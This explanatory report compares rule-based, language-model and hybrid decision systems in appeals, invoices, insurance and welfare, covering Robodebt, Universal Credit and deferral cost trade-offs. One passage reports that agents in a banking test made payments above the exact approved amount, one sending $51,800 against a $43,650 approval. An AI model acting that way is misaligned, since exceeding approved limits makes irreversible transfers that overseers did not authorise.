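3. Group the errors by cause and write one patch for each group.
4. Rerun earlier cases, and discard the patch if accuracy on them drops by more than two points.

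After the corrections, the five models averaged 78.9% with the rules, but the team measured this on the same 111 cases it had used for the corrections. The method resembles Ripple Down Rules, but its safeguard is weaker because it allows some new errors on old cases. On a test set of about 1,000 cases, a two-point tolerance allows about 20 new errors, so a patch could get every case of a rare kind wrong and still pass.

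Some of the corrections concerned undocumented quirks of the company's software. Zha and colleagues call these *trap rules*. In the third round, for example, they added a rule to reject an appeal if the record showed a code for shared liability. Two rounds later, accuracy fell to 70%. The six errors had two causes, one of which was that the software displays the current liability code, not the original one. A reviewer might have changed the code from packaging damage to shared liability during the same review, so the code could be a result of the decision the rule was meant to predict. The corrected rule ignores the code and uses the reviewer's comments about what was done. Accuracy returned to 90% in the next round.

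For daily use, the team wrote the rules as a Python program of 1,193 lines. It applies them in a fixed order, and the first rule that reaches a decision settles the case. The program ran for 22 days in an advisory role, while human auditors still decided every appeal. Someone experienced in the work tried replacing the 62 rules with a simpler set of four, without rerunning earlier cases. That version averaged 66.8% on the 111 cases, worse than using no rules.

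### The right baseline

About three-quarters of appeals deserve approval, so a program that approves everything is right that often. The table compares the other systems with this baseline on three sets of real cases. The team developed the rules on the first set, assembled the second just before the 22 days began, and wrote some late rules after looking at the third.

| System | Development set (993 cases) | Held-out set (1,462) | Recent week (894) |
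|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 74.6% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Earlier system, language model only | 72.7% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with the refined rules as instructions | 69.8% | – | – |
| Compiled rules | 79.6% | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| Compiled rules with a language model as fallback | 78.6% | 74.4% | 72.5% |

The compiled rules beat the earlier system by about seven points, but that system did worse than the baseline of approving everything. The rules beat this baseline by five points on the development set but by only 0.7 points on the held-out set, which is about ten cases out of 1,462 and well within the margin of error.

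Accuracy understates what the rules achieve, because a program that approves everything never catches an invalid appeal. Zha and colleagues therefore also report the *F1 score* for rejections, which combines the precision *P* of the rejections with recall *R*, another name for sensitivity (here, the share of invalid appeals that the system rejects):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. On the development set, the compiled rules had a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.39, which gives an F1 of 0.50. The same rules, given as instructions to Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, scored 0.17, and approving everything scores zero. Of about 252 invalid appeals, the compiled rules rejected about 98 and approved the other 154. They also rejected 44 valid appeals. On the held-out set, their F1 fell to 0.38.

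These scores may be too high because the correct answer for each case is the auditor's final decision, and auditors in the live system saw the program's recommendation before deciding. Zha and colleagues suggest having some auditors decide without seeing it, which would show how much the advice influences them.

### A default that beats the fallback

Many appeals contain some evidence but nothing decisive. If the audit record shows intact packaging and no other rule has settled the case, the program approves the appeal by default and gives a standard reason. The program also has a fallback that sends unresolved cases to a language model, but the fallback never runs because the default comes first. According to the system's documentation, the model handled under 1% of cases, but the team counted and found that it handled none.

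To test whether the fallback would help, the team removed the default and let Claude Opus 4.6 decide those cases. The model received 13.3% of cases in the development set, 15.6% in the held-out set and 19.7% in the recent week. Accuracy fell by 1.0, 2.9 and 4.3 points, respectively.

The size of the loss reveals how the model did on the cases it received. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a study of cheap models backed by expensive ones, uses the fact that two systems can differ in accuracy only on the cases they decide differently. Here, this gives

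$$\text{change in accuracy} = \text{share passed on} \times (\text{accuracy of fallback} - \text{accuracy of default})$$

with both accuracies measured on the cases passed on. Dividing 1.0 by 0.133 gives a gap of about 7.5 points. On the other two sets, the gap is about 19 and 22 points. For the unresolved cases, then, consulting the model was considerably worse than approving every appeal unread.

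This is because the model can change the outcome only by rejecting an appeal. Each correct rejection adds one right decision and each incorrect one removes one, so the fallback raises accuracy only if more than half of its rejections are right. Across the development set, only 23% of Opus's rejections were right without the rules and 29% with them. Zha and colleagues attribute the entire loss to valid appeals that the model rejected, but their counts show only ten more such errors in the recent week, when accuracy fell by the equivalent of 38 cases.

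Accuracy also counts both kinds of error equally. According to a comment in the program, the company prefers wrongly rejecting an appeal, which someone can review again, to wrongly approving one, which is irreversible. The default favors the opposite error. If a wrong approval were three times as bad as a wrong rejection, the fallback would be worth using if more than a quarter of its rejections were right.

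A failure in the experiment itself almost went unnoticed. In the first run, a network setting blocked every call to the model, and the program approved the affected cases instead, so the fallback appeared to make almost no difference. The team noticed the problem only when it looked at the reasons recorded for each case and found none written by the model.

### When passing cases on does help

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of automatic marking for schools, gives two conditions for a fallback to improve results. The cases passed on must be harder for the first stage, and the fallback must do better on them than the first stage would have. Both conditions held for a pair of Claude models, which came close to the larger model's accuracy while passing on only 7% of answers. The second condition did not hold at SF Express.

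The first condition would also be hard to meet there. The program rates its confidence in each decision, but on one test it rated its confidence "high" for 70% of its correct decisions and 64% of its incorrect ones. A fallback that took over only when confidence was low would therefore miss most of the errors.

Even with a good fallback, the first stage may save less work than designers hope. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a small model judged which of two answers was better and sent uncertain pairs to a larger one. On one benchmark, the combination came within a point of the larger model's accuracy but sent it 80% of the pairs. On another, the developers had set the threshold using 78 examples that proved unusually easy. The small model sent on only 16% of pairs, and accuracy was 17 points lower than the larger model's. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that when the fallback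 was the best model available, adding a cheaper first stage changed accuracy by between −2.1 and +1.3 points. All three studies used a model rather than rules in the first stage, so they are only indirect evidence about the SF Express design.

A more cautious design sends unresolved cases to a person. In a version that Handschuh and colleagues describe, the language model attaches its assessment to the case as a note and makes no decisions. They have demonstrated this design but not measured how well it works.

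Rules can also lose unusual cases that have no default. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that summarised industrial shift logs for the next crew. A language model alone produced correctly formatted summaries, but none had all the required sections. The engineers then had ordinary code copy the facts and left only classification to the model. This version produced complete summaries for 47% of 15 synthetic logs.

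All the failures occurred on shifts when the operator had recorded no system conditions. The code wrote "nothing to report" only if there was at least one record, so it left the section blank on quiet shifts. Readers could not tell whether a blank section meant an uneventful shift or a software fault. After the engineers added explicit entries for these shifts, every summary was complete.

### The opposite result on 139 cases

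Zha and colleagues also ran the compiled rules on 139 appeals from the experts' recorded work that nobody had used to refine the rules. This time a language model without any rules did best.

| System | Accuracy | Precision of rejections | Recall of rejections | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 77.0% | – | 0 | 0 |
| Compiled rules | 74.1% | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with the first draft of the rules | 74.1% | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
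| Claude Opus 4.6 with the refined rules | 77.2% | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 without rules | 82.7% | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The compiled rules did worse than approving everything, partly because the mix of cases was different. Disputes about insufficient cushioning made up 10.8% of this set but only 1.6% of the development set, and the program got a third of them wrong.

The program also lacked a rule from the written version, under which an earlier audit finding stands unless the appellant brings new evidence. Of the 23 invalid appeals that the program approved, a language model following refined rules rejected 22, and this rule appeared consistently in its reasoning. Adding the rule to the program would have gained less than two points on the development set, below the team's threshold for a worthwhile change, but about six points on the 139 cases. The people choosing which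 rules to compile went by the average, which neglects rare cases in the same way as training a model to minimise average error.

The 8.6-point gap between the compiled rules and Opus is only 12 cases, so a different sample could shrink it considerably. Opus's own results vary much more. Without rules, it scored 82.7% on these cases but 43.8% on the development set, where it had only a minimal prompt. With the refined rules, it scored 65.7% on the 111 earlier cases when it read the raw text of the company's web pages and 79.6% when it read a short structured record. Whether rules or "a language model" scores higher can therefore depend on how carefully the model's input was prepared.

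The value of written rules also depends on the model using them. The first draft of the rules lowered Opus's accuracy by 8.6 points but raised the accuracy of Kimi K2.5, a weaker model on this task, from 50.4% to 73.2%. Zha and colleagues think that strong models follow explicit rules even when their own reasoning is better. With the refined rules, Opus was still less accurate than with no rules, but it caught 90% of invalid appeals instead of 56%. A company concerned mainly about irreversible approvals might prefer the refined rules.

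### Invoices that must not be paid

At SF Express, the model replaced the default. At the payment desk described at the beginning, rules and a model instead both examine every case, and the stricter verdict applies. Handschuh and colleagues report a test of this design from an entry to Hack Apertus, a contest for software built on the open Swiss language model Apertus. They took the figures from the entry's result files and did not rerun the test.

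The entry used the smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus and 500 synthetic invoices, of which 300 must not be paid. The combined system paid an invoice only if both the model and a set of code checks approved it. The developers also ran a blind test on a larger set before they added some later checks. The table shows how many of the bad invoices each system paid. The third row is calculated from the two above it.

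| System | First set (300 bad invoices) | Blind set (600) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 178 | 337 |
| Code checks alone | 89 | 174 |
| Both, if their errors were independent | about 53 | about 98 |
| Both, as measured | 0 | 29 |

If the model and the checks made errors independently, the share of bad invoices that got past both would be the product of their separate miss rates. That would be 178/300 × 89/300, or 17.6%, on the first set (about 53 invoices) and 16.3% on the blind set (about 98). The measured numbers are far lower, so the model and the checks tended to miss different invoices.

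Suppose, for example, that 150 invoices have a wrong amount, which the checks always catch and the model always misses, and another 150 have a suspicious message, which the model always catches and the checks always miss. Each system alone would pay 150 bad invoices. If their errors were independent, the two together would pay about 75, but here they pay none. The result supports combining methods that examine different evidence, even when each is weak alone. Two language models checking each other would be unlikely to do so well, because they often make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found.

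It also shows that separate error rates don't reveal how well a model and a set of checks will work together. The model paid 59% of the bad invoices in one set and 56% in the other, and the checks paid 30% and 29%, yet the combined system missed none in one set and almost 5% in the other. The blind result is the better guide to unfamiliar invoices, since developers can tune a system to a set they know. The later checks may have caught some of the 29 missed invoices, but only another blind set could show whether they also closed gaps nobody had noticed.

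The stricter system held 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices (3.5%), while the model alone held 2 (1%). Legitimate invoices would make up a larger share of those held in a real company, where far fewer than 60% of invoices are bad. If 1% were bad, more than three-quarters of the invoices held would be legitimate, even if the system caught every bad one. Handschuh and colleagues give no figure for legitimate invoices in the blind test.

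The design also depends on holding a case when an answer is missing. Handschuh and colleagues found two programs connected with the contest that did the reverse, so that a technical fault would have looked like an approval. One recorded "yes" when it could not reach the model that was supposed to judge a case, and the other recorded "clean" when it could not read a reply.

### Newer models

Claude Opus 4.6 and the small Apertus model are both well behind the strongest models of late 2026. A better model would probably reject fewer valid appeals and pay fewer bad invoices, so adding rules would help less. The newest comparisons do not yet include the strongest models, but they give some idea of which advantages of rules are likely to last.

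Language models may be able to apply complicated rules correctly. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on a construction insurance policy with an exclusion and five layers of exceptions. In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 56 of 58 cases right. By April, it got all 58 right, as well as 16 more, although OpenAI had not announced a version change. Two Claude models also had perfect scores.

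The three authors then wrote 20 harder cases, and three of the four model configurations they tried got the same one wrong. It concerned a £200 million project, large enough for extra cover, but the claim had already failed an earlier condition, so the extra cover never applied. GPT-5.4 got it right only when set to reason before answering. The compiled rules scored 100% throughout, but the answer key came from the same rules, and the authors' company sells the software that runs them. The authors argue more convincingly that a model's behaviour can change without notice, while compiled rules stay the same until someone edits them.

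Working out the facts of a claim remains harder. *InsClaimBench* (October 2026) contains 3,780 synthetic claims for car, property and health insurance. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, made the right decision on whether to pay in 80% of them. Human experts judged about a tenth of the claims and were right in 97% of those. When tested on one rule at a time, the model was right 95.5% of the time, but it got every rule right in only 36.9% of claims. Independent errors would produce roughly the same result, since a claim involves about 23 rules and 0.955²³ is about 35%.

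Code could combine the model's answers about individual rules without logical errors, but the gain might be small. In 5% of claims, GPT-5.6 Sol judged every rule correctly and still reached the wrong decision, and code would fix all of these. In another 48%, it made at least one error about a rule but reached the right decision, and code that relied on its answers would get some of these wrong. The model was weakest at establishing what had happened and what caused the loss, which it got right in 73% of claims, and rules cannot supply that judgement.

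Handschuh and colleagues compared a model that conducted interviews and applied all the rules itself with a hybrid in which rules chose each question and the model only phrased it and judged the reply. The model alone did about as well as the hybrid with up to 48 questions, but at 96 questions it decided only 31 of 60 cases correctly. The hybrid was right in all 770 of its runs.

The strongest remaining case for rules is in enforcing firm limits on what a system may do. In *Bank-World* (2026), a test of AI agents on banking tasks, some payments required approval for an exact amount. Three of the four agents broke this requirement, in 17 of 64, 13 of 63 and 11 of 61 attempts, while the fourth never did in 67. One agent sent $51,800 with approval for only $43,650, although it had read that the request for the larger sum was still pending. A single rule in the payment software, requiring an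 approval on file for the exact amount, would have stopped all 41 payments.

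## Welfare payments where the rule itself drops cases

A rule can prevent incorrect payments only if it calculates the right amount. Australia's Robodebt scheme and Britain's Universal Credit both calculated amounts with explicit rules rather than a learned model, and both wrongly took money from people whose pay did not arrive in the pattern the designers had assumed.

### The fortnightly test and the shortcut

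Under Australia's Social Security Act 1991, a person's income support for a fortnight depends on what they earned in that fortnight, so someone with no work for a few weeks gets help during those weeks. But employers reported each worker's pay to the tax office as a total for the year, or for whatever part of the year they chose.

Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used those totals to look for past overpayments. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method:

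1. Take the person's employment income for the year from tax records.
2. Divide it equally among the fortnights of the year.
3. Compare this average with the income the person reported for each fortnight on benefit.
4. If the average is higher, invite the person to prove that the report was right.
5. If the person does not, demand repayment of the difference in benefit.

A simplified example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a benefit of A$600 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150. Someone earns A$2,000 in each of ten fortnights without claiming, then loses the job and claims for the remaining sixteen fortnights with no income. The person correctly receives 16 × 600 = A$9,600 and owes nothing. Averaging spreads the A$20,000 of earnings over all 26 fortnights, at about A$769 each, and so produces a debt of

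$$16 \times 0.5 \times \left(\frac{20{,}000}{26} - 150\right) \approx \text{A\$}4{,}954$$

The person would have to repay more than half of a benefit that was correct to the dollar.

Averaging gives the right answer if income is the same every fortnight, or if the person claims all year and the payment formula has no thresholds. If every dollar reduced the benefit by 50 cents, with no free allowance and no income cut-off, the total reduction would be half the year's income however it was spread. With thresholds, the timing matters, and averaging can overstate or understate the debt. Someone who claims all year and earns an undeclared A$300 every second fortnight is overpaid by A$75 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$975 in total. Their average income is A$150 a fortnight, exactly the free allowance, so averaging shows no debt.

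The real system often averaged earnings over the employment period the employer reported, rather than over the whole year. In the first example, exact dates would have kept all the earnings within the ten working fortnights and produced no debt. But employers could report the whole financial year, even for someone who had worked only part of it.

Deanna Amato, whose court case ended the practice, was in nearly the same position as the person in the example. She worked full-time for the first half of a tax year and then claimed a student payment for the second half. Her story appears in an Austaxpolicy analysis of data prepared for the Royal Commission, the public inquiry that reported on Robodebt in July 2023. Among people with earnings while on benefit, under 3% of those on youth payments had stable income over a year, compared with about 5% on unemployment and student payments and 5–10%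 on parenting payments. Most of the others had large swings in income, and more than 80% of them had periods when it was over A$200 a fortnight above or below their average.

The designers had not allowed for uneven income, even though it was common and the steady earners for whom the shortcut worked were rare. Checking a small random sample of files against payslips would have revealed the problem.

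### Fewer checks and a new burden of proof

Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services already matched tax records against benefit records, but it used a mismatch only as a reason to look further, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Each year it picked about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. Officers sometimes used averages, but often with the recipient's agreement that the figure reflected real earnings.

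Robodebt was meant to process 866,857 mismatches from three tax years, which would have taken 43 years at the old rate. The government expected a package of measures, mostly Robodebt, to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. After the full launch in September 2016, the system sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as officers had previously reviewed in a year.

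Recipients now had to disprove the debt. Some had to account for earnings from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department itself had the power to demand these records.

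If a person did not reply, Robodebt averaged their income by default and could raise a debt on that basis. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact, and some letters were bound to go to old addresses. When an answer is missing, the hybrid payment desk instead holds the transfer for a person to check.

Replying truthfully could have the same result. The letter asked people to confirm their employer and their total earnings for the period. Many did because the total was right, and nobody had warned them that the system would then spread it evenly across the period. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The department could also add a 10% penalty without evidence that the person had failed to report anything.

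### How the errors stayed hidden

Silent failures usually leave no trace in the statistics, but false debts made the department's figures look better. According to passages of the Commission's report collected in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, managers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the savings achieved, and a debt that nobody owed counted towards both.

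In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that went to ministers in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that the way income was assessed would not change. The pilot suggested that about 60% of the planned reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate, but the department went ahead. A staff member later told a journalist that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that people or their employers had already supplied.

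In December 2016 and January 2017, newspapers and social media carried many accounts of wrong debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. Social Services officials supplied a new legal opinion that allowed averaging as a last resort. When the Ombudsman's office pressed for the earlier advice, the officials gave a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The Ombudsman concluded in an April 2017 report that the debts were accurate given the information available, and ministers later cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

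Appeals also exposed the fault, as members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside a number of debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned. The department corrected those cases but otherwise ignored the rulings. If it disagreed with them, it should have referred them to Social Services for a possible appeal, but it did not. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients were unlikely to hear of them.

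In August 2018, a law firm drafted advice that averaging income was not permissible, but Social Services never had the advice finalised or acted on it. The government changed its position only after two recipients went to the Federal Court in 2019. That September, the Solicitor-General advised that an average could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady over the same period. In November, the government stopped raising debts based on averages alone and settled the case brought by Amato, one of the two recipients.

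### Refunds, settlements and inquiries

*Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds* (Jenkins, 2021) reports that the Federal Court found the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. That is about A$4,100 each, close to the false debt in the simplified example. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. A class action brought a further A$112 million for interest and legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

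The Royal Commission then uncovered new evidence about what officials had known, and the claimants' lawyers appealed against that settlement in September 2024. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) put the additional compensation at A$548.5 million. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) records that the court set aside the original settlement and approved the new one on 23 June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, close to the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements.

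The case is not quite over. In August, the class action's funder took a dispute over its payout to the appeals court (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). In September, parliament passed a bill on the payments (OPAX, 2026, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*). The law was to exempt compensation for about 125,000 people from tax and income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Without the exemption from income tests, a lump sum for a wrongly calculated benefit might have reduced the recipient's current benefit.

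The National Anti-Corruption Commission examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading the Department of Social Services in 2015 and the other by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four. It did not refer either official for prosecution, because key admissions made during its investigation could not be used in a criminal trial.

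### Two paydays in one month

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. Unlike Robodebt, which departed from the law, it followed its regulations exactly and still produced results that a court found irrational.

The system works in monthly *assessment periods*, which start on the day of the month when the person first claimed. A computer adds up the wages that employers reported to the tax authority during the period. For parents and some people with a health condition or disability, it ignores earnings up to a limit, called the *work allowance*, and reduces the benefit by 63% of the rest.

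Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, earned £472 a month and was due her wages on the last working day. She had claimed on 31 August 2017, so each of her periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next. If a month ended on a weekend, her employer paid her a day or two early, and the payment fell into the previous period. That period then had two paydays and the next one had none. With the 2018 work allowance of £192, the calculation for two successive periods goes as follows:

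| Paydays in the two periods | Deduction in the first | Deduction in the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in each | £176 | £176 | £353 |
| Two, then none | £474 | £0 | £474 |

Her wages are the same in both rows, but she loses £121 in the lower one. She can use only one work allowance in the period with two paydays, and she has no earnings to use the other against in the next period. The judgment in her case, *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (Rose, 2020), lists the 2018 paydays of someone with her assessment dates. Four of the twelve periods had no payday. Losing four allowances costs about £484, which is close to Johnson's estimate of £500 a year.

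The monthly swings in payments caused further harm. Claire Woods, another of the four claimants, received over £1,000 in some months and £64 in one. She went to food banks. She also turned down a promotion because receiving the higher salary twice in one period would have left her with no benefit. Claimants could not change their dates by closing their claim and opening another unless they stayed off the benefit for more than six months.

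This was closer to a rare case than uneven earnings were in Australia. The court heard that it might affect 85,000 claimants. The government expected 6.5 million households to be eligible eventually, about half of them in work, so the problem would affect perhaps one working household in 40. It was also predictable, because it depended on weekends and bank holidays, whose dates are known in advance.

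### The government's case and the court's reply

The government accepted that the effect on these claimants was arbitrary, but argued that the system had to run without people. Automation saved administrative costs and let payments respond to a change in circumstances within days, but it required simple inputs, and few were simpler than the amount received in a period. If the department made an exception for early paydays, people with bonuses, commissions or irregular fees might ask for one too.

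The department's witnesses said the computer system had already cost £1.3 billion and needed about £1 billion more. One official said that adding another calculator would mean a complete rebuild costing many hundreds of millions. Another put the minimum cost of a change at £7.35 million, not counting savings lost through delay. According to the department, correcting a case by hand would take about an hour and a half, with a higher risk of error, and the correction would last only until the person changed jobs. At that rate, making one correction for each of 85,000 claimants would take 127,500 hours, or roughly a year's work for 80 people.

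A lower court had found for the claimants in January 2019. The regulations say that earned income is to be "based on" the amounts received, and the judges took this to allow an adjustment when a payment belonged to another month. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because many claimants are paid for work done in other periods, such as a builder who gets a lump sum at the end of a job, and the lower court's reading gave no guidance about which of them needed an adjustment. It concluded that the department had applied the rule as written.

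The claimants still won, because the court found it irrational not to write an exception. Rose rejected the claim that the program could not be modified to detect when a payday coincided with the end of an assessment period and move the second of two similar payments into the next period. Rose thought this would solve most cases, if not all. The regulations already contained many exceptions, and several had been added later without "fatally upsetting the computer". The difficulty of helping people with truly irregular incomes did not justify refusing to help people with regular salaries.

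Rose also examined how the gap had arisen and found nothing in the planning documents to show that anyone had told the minister about early paydays. In 2012, the minister was worried about claimants manipulating their pay, and officials assured the minister that the computer could be set to flag unusual changes in earnings. The final system did not include this check. The data employers reported were also part of the problem. Tax guidance told employers who paid early because of a weekend to report the contractual date instead. If they had done so, people whose contracts set payday as the last day of the month would have been unaffected.

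### The fix and its gaps

Three days after the judgment, a minister told the House of Commons that the government would not appeal, as recorded in StreetGuide's *Universal Credit* (2020). In October 2020, the government introduced regulations letting the department move a monthly payment into a different assessment period, according to an answer published by Parallel Parliament.

These regulations did not settle what should happen about past losses. In December 2020 the government was asked whether claimants would get back the money they had already lost. It replied only that it would reallocate earnings in future, in an answer also on StreetGuide. At least one claimant did better by appealing. In *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)*, on vLex, a tribunal declared four decisions from 2020 unlawful, two of them made before the Court of Appeal's judgment, and told the department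 to make them again. People who lost money in the same way but never appealed have no such ruling.

The judgment also covered only people with monthly salaries. Someone paid every four weeks has 13 paydays a year, so at least one of the 12 assessment periods must contain two. The court did not consider whether such people should have an exception too.

### Two different kinds of mistake

Robodebt's designers replaced an exact rule with an approximation that needed fewer resources, much as engineers replaced the ACAS Xu table with neural networks. Testers with the fortnightly pay records could have found the errors by running both calculations on the same files. The same test would have found nothing wrong with Universal Credit, because the program matched the regulations. The fault was in the regulations, like the questionable entries in the ACAS Xu table, which a perfect copy would reproduce.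 To find it, someone had to ask whether the result made sense for a person with a steady job.

The correct treatment for one group would also have been wrong for the other. One remedy discussed in Johnson's case was averaging income over several assessment periods, which would have worked for her because she earned the same amount every month. Her losses came from counting only the income that arrived in each period, which is close to what Australian law required and what Amato needed. A rule that works for both groups has to distinguish a change in earnings from a change in the date of payment, and neither system did so.

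### What discretion added, and what it cost

Officers in the older Australian system could ask for payslips and conclude that a mismatch had an innocent explanation. This discretion mattered more than having a person handle the case, because a person who has to follow a faulty rule makes the same mistakes as a computer, only more slowly. In 2015, for example, the department ran a manual version of Robodebt in which staff still relied on the tax data to raise a debt when nobody replied.

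British officials also used some discretion before the courts intervened. Universal Credit has a cap on total benefits, but people with high enough monthly earnings are exempt. An early payday could make it look as if someone had earned nothing that month, and so remove the exemption. When the Child Poverty Action Group, a charity, raised such cases, the department arranged a workaround. This helped the people whose cases reached the charity, but others in the same circumstances could lose money if they did not complain.

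Appeals were just as uneven. To challenge a Robodebt, a recipient had to understand a debt notice that did not explain the calculation, and be confident enough to take on a government department. One person could therefore have a false debt cancelled while another with the same debt kept repaying it. The two courts in Johnson's case both found for her but interpreted the same regulation in incompatible ways.

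Discretion was also slow. Johnson and Woods went to court in April 2018, and the new regulations came two and a half years later. In the meantime, the problem recurred every few months. In Australia, averaging ended almost three years after the public outcry. Having people review more cases would shorten such delays, but it would cost more.

An appeal corrects one case, and others benefit only if somebody changes the rule. In Ripple Down Rules, an expert adds a rule whenever the system gets a case wrong. The Australian department had no such step, so it could lose the same argument repeatedly without changing its program. Several of the 57 recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would add one. Officials would identify tribunal decisions that raise important legal questions and bring them to senior staff, the tribunal's successor would publish such decisions,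 and managers would respond to problems that frontline workers report. Other recommendations would give people a clear way to challenge automated decisions, make the rules behind those decisions public so that outside experts can check them, and give a body the power to audit them. The Australian Government accepted 56 of the recommendations, some only in principle. By March 2026, it had carried out those on budget proposals and on cooperation with the Ombudsman, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

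## How designers set coverage against cost

Officials kept staff out of Robodebt because staff cost money and the program decided each case for almost nothing. Designers of efficient pipelines face a milder form of that choice. Deferring a case to a person or a slower method takes more time or money than using the fast system, but wrong decisions also cause harm.

### When a case is worth deferring

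Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out the best policy for a pattern-recognition system that can decline to answer. Under *Chow's rule*, the system defers a case when

$$p \times C_{\text{error}} > C_{\text{deferral}}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the system's own answer is wrong, and the two *C*s are the costs of an error and of a deferral. Suppose a clerk's check costs $5 and wrongly releasing a transfer loses the whole amount. The desk should then defer a $1,900 transfer if the chance of fraud is above 5/1,900, or about 0.26%. For a $100 transfer, the threshold is 5%.

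*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system doesn't need an exact probability. If a deferral costs a fifth as much as an error, the system should answer whenever it is more than 80% likely to be right, whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) uses a version of the rule in which the cost of deferral can vary from case to case. If some errors are worse than others, the system first finds the answer with the lowest expected loss and defers only if that loss is higher than the cost of deferral (*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, 2021).

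Chow's rule assumes that the fallback is always right. If the fallback is wrong with probability *q*, deferral changes the chance of an error from *p* to *q* rather than to zero, and the condition for deferring becomes (*p* − *q*) × *C*(error) > *C*(deferral). When *p* is below *q*, deferral does harm even if *C*(deferral) is zero, because it makes an error more likely.

Passing uncertain cases to a larger model may not improve accuracy. Johann Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, trained a small model to read reports of clinical trials and answer whether a treatment had raised, lowered or not significantly changed an outcome. It was right on 92.7% of 1,218 questions. A general-purpose model almost eight times its size, untrained on the task, was right on 87.5% and cost eight times as much to run. Passing the least confident 10% of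 questions to the larger model gained about eight correct answers, too few to count as a clear improvement. Passing on the least confident half cut accuracy to 87.7%. The larger model could have corrected at most 37 of the small model's 89 errors, and it was wrong on 100 questions that the small model got right.

### Error against coverage

A designer can try every possible threshold and plot the error rate on the answered cases against coverage. Li's model has an error rate of 7.3% at full coverage and 2.6% at 80% coverage, because the 20% of questions it would defer contain 64 of its 89 errors. It makes no errors on the most confident 35% of questions, but that group has 427 questions, so by the rule of three the true error rate there could be up to 0.7%.

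Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare such curves with a perfect ordering, in which every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. A model with accuracy *a* would then make no errors until coverage reached *a*, and above that its accuracy at coverage *c* would be *a*/*c*. With that ordering, Li's model would make no errors at 80% coverage, so its 25 errors there occur because its confidence scores rank some wrong answers above correct ones.

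Developers often try to improve deferral by *calibration*, which rescales a model's confidence so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Rabanser and Papernot show that this barely changes the curve, because rescaling rarely changes which cases get the lowest confidence. Calibration still helps in applying Chow's rule, which compares an actual probability with a cost. When the probabilities are wrong, a single threshold is no longer best, and separate thresholds for different classes can do better, according to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000).

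Confidence can be a useful signal even for AI agents that carry out long tasks. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), a system that estimated its confidence from past attempts gained 4.8 points of accuracy on average by dropping the 10% of tasks it was least confident about. It was right on 98% of tasks in its most confident tenth and 28% in its least confident tenth. The least confident fifth contained half of all the errors, so an organisation that reviewed only that fifth would miss the other half.

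### A million cases

Suppose an organisation decides a million cases a year. A fast system processes all of them at $0.01 each and defers some to a trained reviewer, who costs $5 a case and is wrong 1% of the time. The designer can defer either the 5% of cases with the lowest confidence scores or the lowest 20%. The fast system's error rate on the cases it keeps is 0.5% if it defers 5% and 0.2% if it defers 20%.

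| | 95% coverage | 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the fast system | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of reviewers | $250,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Total cost | $260,000 | $1,010,000 |
| Errors by the fast system | 4,750 | 1,600 |
| Errors by reviewers | 500 | 2,000 |
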